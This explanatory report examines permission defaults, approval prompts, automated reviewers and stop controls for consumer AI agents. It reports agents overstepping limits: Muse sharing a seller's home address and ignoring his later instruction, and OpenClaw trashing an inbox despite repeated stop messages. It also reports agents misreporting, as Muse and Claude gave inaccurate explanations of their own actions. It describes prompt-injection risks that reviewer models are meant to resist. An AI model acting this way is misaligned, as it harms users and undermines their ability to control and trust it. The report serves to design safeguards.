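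This gap is hard to close with a control like Sentinel. Meta's descriptions of Sentinel mostly concern what leaves the virtual machine, but a notification comes in from the user's phone, so Muse may already have read the message by the time Sentinel has something to check. Encryption doesn't help either, because Signal has already decrypted the message to display it. Limiting Muse's access to notifications by default, until the user chose otherwise, would have prevented this problem.

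The Airbnb booking is harder to interpret. Meta promised that Muse would check with the user before a purchase. If the employee was right, either the check failed or an earlier permission covered the booking. But Meta called the reports isolated incidents, many of them hallucinations (things Muse had made up), and said it had fixed them. Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse had shown people other users' data or invented it. The Guardian had also reported in September that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission.

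Another Muse default may have contributed. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said internally that built-in prompts push the agent to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to invent messages in response. This could explain why one employee received two bank balances during a chat about fishing weather. Even if the balances were false, the user had no easy way to know that. An agent that starts conversations by default has more chances to make such mistakes, so a cautious default would also limit when it may act without a request.

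### ChatGPT's four permission levels

ChatGPT asks more or less often depending on a setting that the user can apply to the whole account, to one app or to one connected account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late August 2026, lists four levels:

- **Always ask.** ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes a change.
- **Allow read actions.** It reads without asking, but asks before making a change.
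- **Allow low-risk actions.** It approves low-risk actions automatically. For a higher-risk action, it may ask the user or refuse.
- **Allow all actions.** It carries out any supported action without further approval prompts.

A new personal account appears to start on "Allow low-risk actions", the second-loosest level. OpenAI says this setting applies when nothing else overrides it.

When a new user asks ChatGPT to answer an email from her landlord, ChatGPT first has to find and read the email. It can do this without asking for her approval if OpenAI rates the action low-risk. It then proposes a reply. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing who can see a document, making a purchase and sharing financial or health information. ChatGPT may therefore display a card showing the proposed action. The user can refuse the action,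 approve it once or allow future low-risk actions through the same account. For some personal accounts, the card also offers "Always allow".

This default would probably help the woman who pressed Skip on every setup screen. Forwarding her bank statement would mean both sending an email and sharing financial information, so ChatGPT should ask her or refuse. But OpenAI says only that such actions "may" need review, and a user can't tell in advance how a particular one will be rated. "Allow read actions" is easier to predict because ChatGPT asks before every change. The stricter levels are opt-in, though. The user has to open Settings, then Plugins, then Permissions, and that menu may not appear until she has installed a plugin that includes an app.

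OpenAI leaves its loosest level, "Allow all actions", out of the standard account-wide menu, so a user who wants it has to choose it for a particular app or connected account. Someone tired of approving calendar changes can't use one click to also let ChatGPT act on her email without approval. "Always allow" is also unavailable for actions that OpenAI thinks need additional safety review.

None of these levels disconnects an account. If a user changes her mailbox from "Allow low-risk actions" to "Always ask", ChatGPT asks more often but still has access to the mailbox until she disconnects the account.

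### How the defaults worked in independent tests

Companies describe what a control should do, and Michael and Roesner checked what users actually got. They tested the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They made a new account for each in a clean browser or virtual machine so that earlier settings couldn't interfere. Where the agent allowed it, they granted access to a test mailbox or folder. They asked for tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under each available setting. They then revoked access and tried the tasks again.

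Four of the five agents used approval prompts at least some of the time, and Claude and Codex did so by default.

Claude let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request, but the log is better evidence because models often explain their own behaviour wrongly.

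The "Needs approval" setting didn't guarantee an approval prompt, and neither did any other setting. A user who wanted to approve every action could only block the tool entirely. In this case, the researchers had asked for a draft, and even an unwanted draft does little harm.

Claude Cowork made it hard to revoke access to a folder. Once a user had let it read or delete files there, that session kept the permission. Cowork's dialog implied that starting a new task would end the permission, and new sessions did start without it. But the old session stayed in the app's history, and reopening it restored the same access, so a user could accidentally let Cowork delete files again months later. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to revoke access permanently were to use the operating system's own controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

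ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings. It used Gmail without asking for approval, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat needed approval for the same kind of action. A limit on a connected mailbox does little if the agent can open the same mailbox in a browser, so the limit has to cover every route the agent can take to the mailbox.

OpenAI has since changed at least one of these products. In the tests, ordinary ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. By late August, OpenAI's help page described several ways to do so, and a default that allows some actions automatically. Settings vary by account, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Apart from that, ChatGPT's default became looser over the summer, as OpenClaw's did in the spring. The findings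 on Claude, Claude Cowork and agent mode date from mid-2026, and the companies may have changed those products too.

### Why companies let software approve actions

Approval prompts lose their value when people stop reading them. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. The prompts therefore rarely stopped anything, but most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. Anthropic then built an "auto mode", in which a model decides which actions may go ahead.

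A reviewing model saves the user effort, but the user may not know when it is deciding or why. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that the user could barely control. Codex handled the choice more openly than Claude. Its automatic review was off by default, and users could see the setting and change it at any time. However, the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't allow automatic review for reading files and keep the prompts for sending messages.

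Academic researchers have proposed other approaches. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let users set permissions for an agent, and looked for three features:

- Twelve reduced the work for users, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language or by predicting which permissions a task needs.
- Eleven expressed the rules in a precise, formal way.
- Twelve enforced the rules without leaving the decision to an AI model, so that the same request always gets the same answer.

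They concluded that no system fully achieved all three. That may be slightly too harsh, because their own lists include FORGE under every heading. However, FORGE uses AI to turn the user's words into formal rules, and a mistake at that stage would make the software enforce the wrong rule.

Most of the commercial agents offered some way to change or revoke a permission later, but only six of the 21 academic systems clearly did. The ability to change permissions matters for defaults because few people know on the first day what they will want an agent to do.

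Isolation reduces the number of decisions anyone has to make. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that if passwords and keys never enter the agent's closed-off environment, neither an attacker nor the model can leak them from there. Muse uses the same principle. The protection needs no prompt and works from the first day, even if the user has never heard of it. However, isolation does little to protect a connected mailbox.

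### How Chrome checks an agent's actions

Google built a second model, the User Alignment Critic, into Chrome to check whether each action proposed by the main Gemini model serves the user's goal and reject those that don't. The main model reads web pages to decide what to do next, so a malicious page can influence it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the critic receives a description of the action but not the page's unfiltered content, so an instruction hidden there can't reach it directly. If the critic keeps rejecting proposals, the agent can hand the task back to the user.

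Muse's Sentinel checks for a permission that covers an action, while Chrome's critic checks whether the action fits the task. If a user asks for a T-shirt and a web page gets the agent to open her email, the critic should detect that email is unrelated to the task, even if she has never set a rule about it. It would be less likely to detect an attack that resembles the task, such as a page that steers the agent to a fraudulent T-shirt shop. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the main model.

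Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use during a task. This is meant to stop the agent from reading a logged-in bank account while shopping, for instance. The full design has one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Google's first version had only the second list.

Some of Chrome's approval prompts are more dependable than others. Before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, ordinary software checks the address against a fixed list and asks the user. The agent also has to ask before it signs in with a password saved in Google's password manager, and the model never gets direct access to the password. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause". The software has to recognise that a click would complete a purchase, and websites label that button in many different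 ways. The fixed list avoids this problem but misses any bank that isn't on it.

### The operating system as a second layer

An agent that runs on a phone or computer is also limited by the operating system's permissions. These help when the agent's own defaults are too loose, because the agent's maker can't simply switch them off. They probably explain why Muse could read Signal messages on Android but not on an iPhone. *I'll Wait* (Gruber, 2026) points out that Apple confines iPhone apps to their own data, and that Muse's iPhone app has to follow the same rules as any other.

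The Mac version of Muse can do much more, including operating the computer. People have to download it from the web because Apple generally doesn't allow apps with such powers in the Mac App Store. A user therefore gets very different protection on her phone and her laptop, even if she thinks of Muse as one product.

A dispute in September showed how the second layer can limit an agent's access to data. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had read his private messages without permission, which Meta denied. The developer Manton Reece tested whether this was possible by adding code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) found that macOS would not let the app open the Messages database unless the user had granted it Full Disk Access. When he tried to get the data through another program, Terminal, macOS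 showed a prompt that Aten would probably have noticed.

Reece concluded that Muse was unlikely to have read the database without permission. He also noted that Muse had invented its first explanation, which made it harder to establish what had happened. His test covered only the database and the route through Terminal. Two months later, Reuters got Muse to read Signal messages on a Mac through screenshots and accessibility tools, which don't require opening a database.

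Full Disk Access exists mainly so that backup programs can copy everything on a Mac, and it bypasses most of the system's privacy protections. In October 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten the permission. It said some developers were using it in ways that could expose files, emails, messages and browsing history, including things written by people who had never installed the app (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*). Under the new controls, users must take explicit action to grant access. Engadget reported on November 17 that Apple had released the change.

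The change makes it harder for someone rushing through an agent's setup to give it access to the whole disk without realising it. It also applies to every agent on the Mac, including those from small companies with nothing like Sentinel. But the decision is still the user's, and a company can still use its agent's setup screen to say that the product works best with full access. Limiting file access also doesn't stop an agent with permission to view the screen from seeing what is displayed there.

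The operating system also can't protect an account that the agent reaches from the cloud. When a user connects her mailbox to Muse, the email travels from her mail provider to Meta's virtual machine without passing through her Mac. The mail provider could add a second layer of protection, for example by offering access that allows reading but not sending. Meta lets users choose this for email, but a user who hurries through setup is protected only if that option is already selected.

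## Which permissions should an agent have before the user has chosen any?

Meta designed Muse to ask before it sends a message, but in September 2026 Muse gave a Toronto man's home address to a stranger without his knowledge. The man had clicked "Allow Always" earlier that week. An agent's starting permissions therefore have to define both when the agent asks and how much one click can authorise.

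### One permission, several consequences

Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard. He entered his address as the pickup location. Muse then offered him two options for his Marketplace messages, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. Robb chose the second, "thinking it would still send approvals to accept offers later down the line".

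On Saturday a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse answered at once, agreed on a price and sent him the address. Usman arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter, and Muse wrote "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. Usman left after 20 minutes. An hour later Muse apologised to him in Robb's name.

Meta told Robb that "Allow Always" had let Muse answer all his future Marketplace messages using the information he had provided. This included the address, which was part of a template for replies to buyers, according to KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story. Meta also said it would make the choice clearer. Muse told Robb instead that it had wrongly combined the pickup location with his approval of automatic replies, and added, "I never asked for consent."

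Meta's account is probably more accurate, although Meta has a reason to prefer an explanation in which its controls worked. If that account is right, the permission was too broad, whereas Muse's account implies that the agent went beyond a narrower one. Software that required a separate permission for giving out the address would have stopped the message in either case.

Robb's one click allowed Muse to answer questions, negotiate, accept an offer, reveal where he lives and invite a stranger there. According to Meta, that permission covered the message with the address, so Sentinel, which checks Muse's outgoing actions, had no reason to stop it.

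Robb later told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test whether it complied. Muse still gave the address to five people. It also seemed to offer another of his items for $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error. The address rule and the minimum price were only instructions to the model, not permission limits.

### How people answer approval prompts

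Asking for permission every time avoids the breadth of "always", but it can lead to what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". Its post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

Most of those prompts were probably for routine commands. To find out how people respond to a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

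The testers had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for the reviewer, which became Claude Code's default a week later. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss because the setting was equally artificial throughout.

Many users go further and turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

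Professionals describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true figures may be worse.

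In the same survey, 98% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Yet 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 59% would never give it their email or other personal information. "Read-only" can therefore sound harmless to people who would refuse if they knew what the agent was going to read.

### When users write the rules

Another approach is to let users decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were "overreach" because they went beyond the tasks.

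| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI reviewer allows some actions and asks about the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user writes rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The user-written rules blocked the smallest share of overreach. After statistical adjustment, that share was 20.1 percentage points lower than with case-by-case approval, with an uncertainty range of 8.1 to 32.1 points. The gap between the rules and the AI reviewer was smaller and could be due to chance.

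Participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four things: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which postponed the decision. When prompted, participants mostly said yes. The assistant carried out 148 overreaching actions under these rules, and the user had approved 133 of them.

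People who had written rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, while people who were asked about every action approved 40%. Perhaps setting a rule made the first group feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't show this, because that group saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask".

The results for private information are the most useful for choosing a default. Both of the actions in this category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the tasks. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". Participants had no way to know in advance that "never" would leave their tasks unaffected, but the maker of an agent is in a better position to know because it can study thousands of ordinary tasks.

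Yan's study was a short simulation in which nobody could lose real money or files. Some participants joined the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar when they were excluded. No rule was preselected, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do with rules that were already in place.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of involving the user in three scenarios. Input from the user made the agent safer, and help from AI reduced the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every scenario. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule, which, as Yan points out, could suit one case but be wrong for the next. The "users" in this study were simulated too, so it can reveal weaknesses in a design but not how often real people would run into them.

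### A starting policy

These results suggest organising permissions by consequence, so that permission to answer messages doesn't include permission to give out an address. An agent can act without asking if the user can undo the action and nobody else sees it. It should ask before an action that reaches other people or commits the user's money. If refusing an action would barely inconvenience the user, the software should refuse it without asking, since people approve so many of the requests they see.

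| Consequence | Default | Scope | Expiry | What may widen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Allowed in connected accounts, but bank, health and chat accounts stay closed | The account or folder the user named; no notifications or screen contents | End of the task, or 30 days for a scheduled task | The user opens another source for a task |
| Draft | Allowed | Drafts, notes and calendar entries that only the user can see | None | Nothing to widen |
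| Send | Ask, showing the whole message and the recipient; public posts and bulk messages are off | One message to one recipient | On sending, or after 24 hours | The user allows a named recipient or a fixed reply |
| Delete | Move to trash; permanent deletion is off | Up to 100 items per task | End of the task | The user approves a larger batch, or allows permanent deletion in one folder |
| Spend, or agree to a price | Ask | One deal with one shop or person, up to a stated total | When the deal is done, or after an hour | The user sets a price limit for a named shop or listing |
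| Disclose personal data | Ask, naming the data and the recipient; passwords and identity numbers are off | One item to one recipient | On sending | The user allows that item for a named recipient or group |

If an action has several consequences, the strictest rule applies. Messaging a buyer an address also discloses it, so permission to send messages isn't enough.

By default, the agent can read data without asking the user, but only within a narrow scope, because reading can't be undone. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. A user can disconnect a bank account, but the agent may have read years of transactions by then.

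Only the user should be able to widen a permission, and only on a screen that the agent can't operate. Silence shouldn't count as consent, and neither should anything in an email or on a web page. Repeated approvals shouldn't widen a permission automatically, because they may reflect fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warn, but they could prompt the agent to offer a change. After several approved messages to the user's sister, for example, the agent might offer to stop asking before it messages her while still asking about new recipients, which is similar to a suggestion in Yan's study.

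Permissions also need to be easy to take back. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which a user can type "grant access to calendar for July" and get a permission for that month alone. But permissions can overlap, and deleting one doesn't remove access that another still grants. The settings page should show what the agent can do now and warn the user when deleting a permission changes nothing.

### Which parts of the policy have evidence behind them

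Nobody seems to have given new users a policy like this one and followed what happened. The separate parts have different amounts of support:

- Experiments support limiting the number of prompts and not relying on users to write their own rules.
- The preference for narrow permissions rests on surveys. In the practitioner study, 81% were more willing to grant access with clear bounds, which doesn't show that they would come to less harm.
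- The expiry times and the limit of 100 items are judgements. A month might turn out to be too long for a scheduled task, or an hour too short for a purchase.

Yan's published list of 18 actions allows a rough check of the defaults. Seven required actions, such as searching the inbox and moving a duplicate file to the trash, would run without a prompt. Seven others, four of them required, would need approval. The software would refuse the remaining four, all overreach: permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading bank transactions and reading private messages.

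The user would then decide whether to allow three overreaching actions: a call to the airport, travel insurance and the lounge pass. If users approved these as often as the participants who were asked about every action, the policy would stop about 78% of overreach with seven prompts. If they approved them as often as the participants who wrote rules, who had higher approval rates, it would stop about 68%. Asking about every action stopped 60% with 18 prompts.

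This estimate is biased in the policy's favor because the policy draws on the same study. It also depends heavily on the reading rule. If the user had given the agent access to her bank and chat accounts for the trip, the agent could read both without a prompt, and the policy would stop only 49% of overreach, which would be worse than asking about everything. Access to such an account should therefore cover only one task, and the screen should show that the agent won't ask again before reading.

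### Enforcing the policy outside the model

A policy written into the model's instructions would fail the way Robb's instructions did, so a separate program, the checker, should enforce it. The checker would work much like Sentinel, except that it would require a current permission for each consequence of an action, and would ask the user or refuse if any was missing. After an approval, it would carry out exactly the action the user saw, so any change would need a new approval.

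A model will often follow its instructions without such a program. *Janus* (2026), which describes an unrelated system of the same name, tested a gate of this kind on an agent that approved loans. The model followed the lending rule when the instructions stated it, so the gate had nothing to block, but when the instructions left the rule out, the model approved as many as six loans outside its mandate and the gate blocked all six. The gate protects the user when the instructions are incomplete, which is hard to rule out for an agent that runs a whole mailbox.

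In the same tests, the gate checked each loan by the amount declared to it, and it paid several loans even though the amount requested was higher. A checker for a consumer agent should therefore read the actual payment or message rather than rely on the model's description of it.

Anthropic relies on its reviewing model instead of a fixed rule. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or most of what the agent has read, so neither the agent nor a malicious web page can easily manipulate it into approving an action. It still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Muse described a similar mistake in Robb's case. A fixed rule that "pickup location"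 never means "send to buyers" would have prevented that mistake.

Fixed rules work only if tools are labelled correctly. When Yan had a model sort tools by consequence and then simulated a "never" rule for each category, 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked got through. A company can label its own agent's tools by hand because there are relatively few. Add-ons from other companies are harder to label, and the checker should ask about any tool that nobody has labelled.

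Sharing personal data is the hardest consequence to detect, because a model can put an address into any sentence. One solution is to keep the address away from the model. The model would write "[home address]", and the checker would fill in the real one after the user approved it, much as Muse already handles passwords. This fails if the agent has seen the address in an old email. The checker could search outgoing messages for the address, but it would miss a description such as "the tower opposite the library".

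Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 academic systems, none of which came with a mathematical proof that its enforcement code works as intended. They argue that such a proof would be worth the effort because this code is a small part of any agent and the safety of the rest depends on it.

### The keyboard sale under this policy

Suppose Robb had set up the same sale with the starting policy in place. He opens his Marketplace messages for this listing and enters his address, which goes to the checker.

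| What Muse did | What would happen under the policy |
|---|---|
| Answered that the keyboard was available | Muse drafts the reply and Robb approves it. He can also allow this fixed reply for all buyers. |
| Negotiated and agreed on a price | Muse drafts each offer. The prompt for accepting one shows the price and Usman's name. |
| Sent the address | A separate prompt shows the address and the recipient. Approval covers Usman only. |
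| Wrote "yep I'm here!" | The message reveals where Robb is, so it needs his approval. He learns that someone is outside. |
| Apologised for missing the buyer | Robb approves it, or writes his own. |
| Gave the address to five friends after he told it to stop | Each friend would need a separate approval, so none of them gets the address. |

If Robb had ignored his phone all day, Usman would have received no reply. Usman might have bought a keyboard from someone else, but he would not have driven his family to an empty apartment. The policy can lose the user a sale, but that is less harmful than a stranger coming to their door.

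Robb might also have approved everything without reading it. The address would still have gone out, but he would have had several chances to notice that he was selling a keyboard that evening. The separate address prompt matters most here. By then he would already have approved a reply and a price, and it would be easy to approve a third identical-looking box without reading it, so the address prompt should look different from the others.

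Enforcing a price limit depends partly on how the tool is designed. If Muse accepts offers through a button with a price field, the checker can compare the number with Robb's minimum and refuse anything lower. If Muse can also suggest a price in ordinary text, the checker may not recognise it as an offer, and Robb would have to catch the $100 error himself when he approved the message.

### Would strict defaults drive new users away?

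A company might fear that people will give up on an agent that keeps interrupting them. Google had the same worry about two-step login. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many new users keep using an agent under strict and loose permissions, so the evidence is indirect.

In Yan's experiment, people who answered 18 prompts were about as willing to use the design they tried for a real assistant as people who answered 11. Both groups completed nearly all the required actions. But the participants were paid, the session lasted about 11 minutes, and nobody could switch to a competitor. Someone who has used an agent for a month might answer differently.

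Evidence from real use of Claude Code is less reassuring. Its users had a strong incentive to keep the product, and many kept it by disabling the prompts. Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, developers using the automated reviewer completed about 25% more code changes. That gap may partly reflect busy developers adopting the reviewer sooner, but frequent prompts clearly slow developers down. The customers who kept Microsoft's security defaults faced far fewer interruptions.

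The starting policy tries to limit permission prompts in the first session, when people decide whether they like a product. A new user can ask for a summary of her morning's mail, get draft replies and clear out old newsletters without seeing a prompt. The first prompt appears when she wants to send something, and by then she has seen what the agent can do. The policy would feel much stricter to someone who wants the agent to run errands while she sleeps. She could allow particular recipients and shops in advance, but anything involving a new one would have to wait for her approval in the morning.

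### Would people approve the remaining prompts by reflex?

Some users would grow careless even with seven prompts a day instead of 18. Seven a day adds up to about 200 a month, and Anthropic's testers had grown careless after 50.

Better permission prompts may help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. In Robb's case, the agent could use a single card to propose selling the keyboard to Usman at the agreed price, with pickup at Robb's home that evening, and to state that Usman would receive the address.

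Anthropic's results also support going further and replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which did far better than people on dangerous coding commands. Everyday tasks may be different, because whether a message is acceptable often depends on facts that only the user knows. The reviewer in Yan's study flagged all seven overreaching actions, but it also flagged three required ones: moving a promotional email to the trash, booking a ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate file. If it had refused everything it flagged, the user would have had no ride. It asked people instead, and they approved 46% of the overreaching actions.

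A reviewer could still be useful as a second check that can refuse an action or add a prompt but can't remove a prompt the policy requires. Its mistakes would then inconvenience the user but could not expose an address.

### People who need different permissions

No single policy suits everyone. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate someone who books through a small specialist travel company and be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport. In the practitioner survey, the 59% who would never give an agent their email or other personal information would have little use for an email agent under any policy.

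Software can learn some of these differences. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a person will allow an agent to share a piece of data. The model was right 66.9% of the time without any of that person's earlier decisions, and a few past choices improved its accuracy. On the first day, an agent has no past choices to learn from, so it would get about one decision in three wrong. That is accurate enough to suggest a setting, but not to decide whether to send someone's address.

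The differences between people are therefore a reason to make permissions easy to widen, but only a weak reason to start with wide ones. A user who finds the agent too cautious will notice within minutes and can change the setting, whereas Robb found out that his agent was allowed to do too much only after a stranger had been to his home.

For a woman who sells fifty items a week from a small shop, a prompt before each buyer gets the shop's address would be pointless, because the address is on her website. She could let Muse send that one address to any Marketplace buyer while she has items listed. This permission would be almost as broad as Robb's, but she would have granted it on a screen about her address, and it would not let Muse accept a price or tell a buyer that she was in.

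## How can a stop control work from the first action?

Permissions won't prevent every mistake, because people approve things they shouldn't and software wrongly predicts what an action will do. When that happens, the user has to be able to stop the agent quickly. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, found she couldn't do this from her phone.

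### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions through WhatsApp. It had worked well for weeks on what she called her "toy" inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, the agent was archiving old mail in some accounts when she asked it to look at her personal inbox too. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

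The agent began clearing the inbox anyway. Yue's screenshots show a command labelled "Nuclear option", meant to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she ran to the Mac mini and later told the agent she had "killed all the processes on the host".

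Yue blamed compaction, in which the agent's software replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long for the model to take in. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she concluded that her instruction had been lost in the process. She wasn't sure this was the only cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one.

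The agent then saved a "hard rule" to its memory requiring it to get explicit approval before acting, but this was only another instruction. A permission limit on deletion would have survived compaction because it sits outside the conversation.

Reports differ on what Yue lost. Axios wrote that the agent deleted files from her Mac. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said it deleted "her entire inbox". Ahmed himself refers to "a few lost emails". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

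The agent removed mail, but there is no good evidence that it deleted files. Yue's posts mention only her inbox, and the commands in her screenshots searched Gmail and trashed messages. Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes the agent as writing afterwards that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". An agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence, but this one matches the commands. The commands also excluded recent mail and mail on a list to keep, so "her entire inbox" is probably an exaggeration.

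Yue could probably have recovered most of the mail. Archived mail stays in the account, and Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days before deleting them permanently, according to Stony Brook University's *Moving a Gmail Message Out of Trash or Spam*. Yue doesn't say in her quoted posts whether she got everything back.

### Why typing "stop" may not work

A message typed into the chat is normally just more input for the model. If a tool is deleting mail, the model won't receive the message until the tool finishes and the software calls the model again. The model then gets "stop" along with the rest of the conversation, including the original task and the tool's results, and it may continue with the task. By default, OpenClaw currently passes a message sent during a run to the model at the next such call, according to its *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

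Software can avoid this by checking for a stop command before the model sees the message. OpenClaw already did so in February, but only for a few exact words. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made after the incident, shows the old list: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The whole message had to match one of these, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. None of Yue's messages did. She didn't specify her version, but if it used this list, "stop" alone might have worked where "STOP OPENCLAW" failed.

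The developers added "stop openclaw", "stop don't do anything" and about a dozen other stop phrases, but "do not do that" still didn't trigger a stop. They added that phrase in test version 2026.2.24-beta.1, along with stop words in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026).

A longer list of stop phrases helps, but it can't cover everything a frightened person might type. The current list doesn't include "stop deleting my email" and no longer includes "wait". Looser matching would cause false alarms, since "stop sending me the weekly summary" is an ordinary request. A button avoids this problem because pressing it always means stop.

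### What a full stop has to reach

An agent may have started helper agents, which are extra model loops that each handle part of a job, and it may have work waiting to run later. A stop that halts only the conversation leaves the helpers running and lets the waiting work start.

| Part | What happens if the stop misses it | What the stop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model loop | The model keeps proposing actions | Stop calling the model and discard any reply still on its way |
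| Action in progress | A command that deletes mail in a loop runs to the end | End it, or finish the current item and go no further |
| Queued and scheduled tasks | The agent starts again in a minute, or at nine the next morning | Clear the queue and suspend every schedule |
| Helper agents | They carry on with their share of the job | Stop each one and block new ones |
| Cloud machines | Work continues after the user closes the app | Send the stop to the company's servers and wait for confirmation |
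| Access tokens (the digital keys to connected accounts) | Anything the stop missed can still open the mailbox | Block their use at once, and let the user cancel them |

OpenClaw's "/stop" command now reaches several of these parts. The central program handles such commands itself, according to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*. *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that "/stop" ends the session's work, clears its queue and cancels its active helpers. The command also reports how many helpers it stopped and how many it failed to stop. The second number matters because a user who sees only "stopped" while two helpers are still running would have no reason to go to the computer.

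The command does not stop processes that the agent deliberately started in the background. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to ask the agent to end them, so the stop again depends on the model. Openclaw Newsletter (2026) describes a fix for another gap, in which "/stop" had no effect while OpenClaw was compacting the conversation at a user's command.

Killing the program, as Yue did, has become less reliable as a last resort. Since OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is useful after a power cut, but tasks may also resume after a user kills the program in alarm. Helpers that the user has explicitly stopped don't resume.

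Closing an app can also just postpone its work. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Cowork skipped scheduled tasks while its desktop app was closed, then ran them when the user reopened it, as Willison noted. ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, listed recurring tasks on a separate web page where users could pause or delete them. Its browser also kept users logged in to websites between sessions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. A user who stopped one task would have had to turn off any recurring tasks and log out of websites separately.

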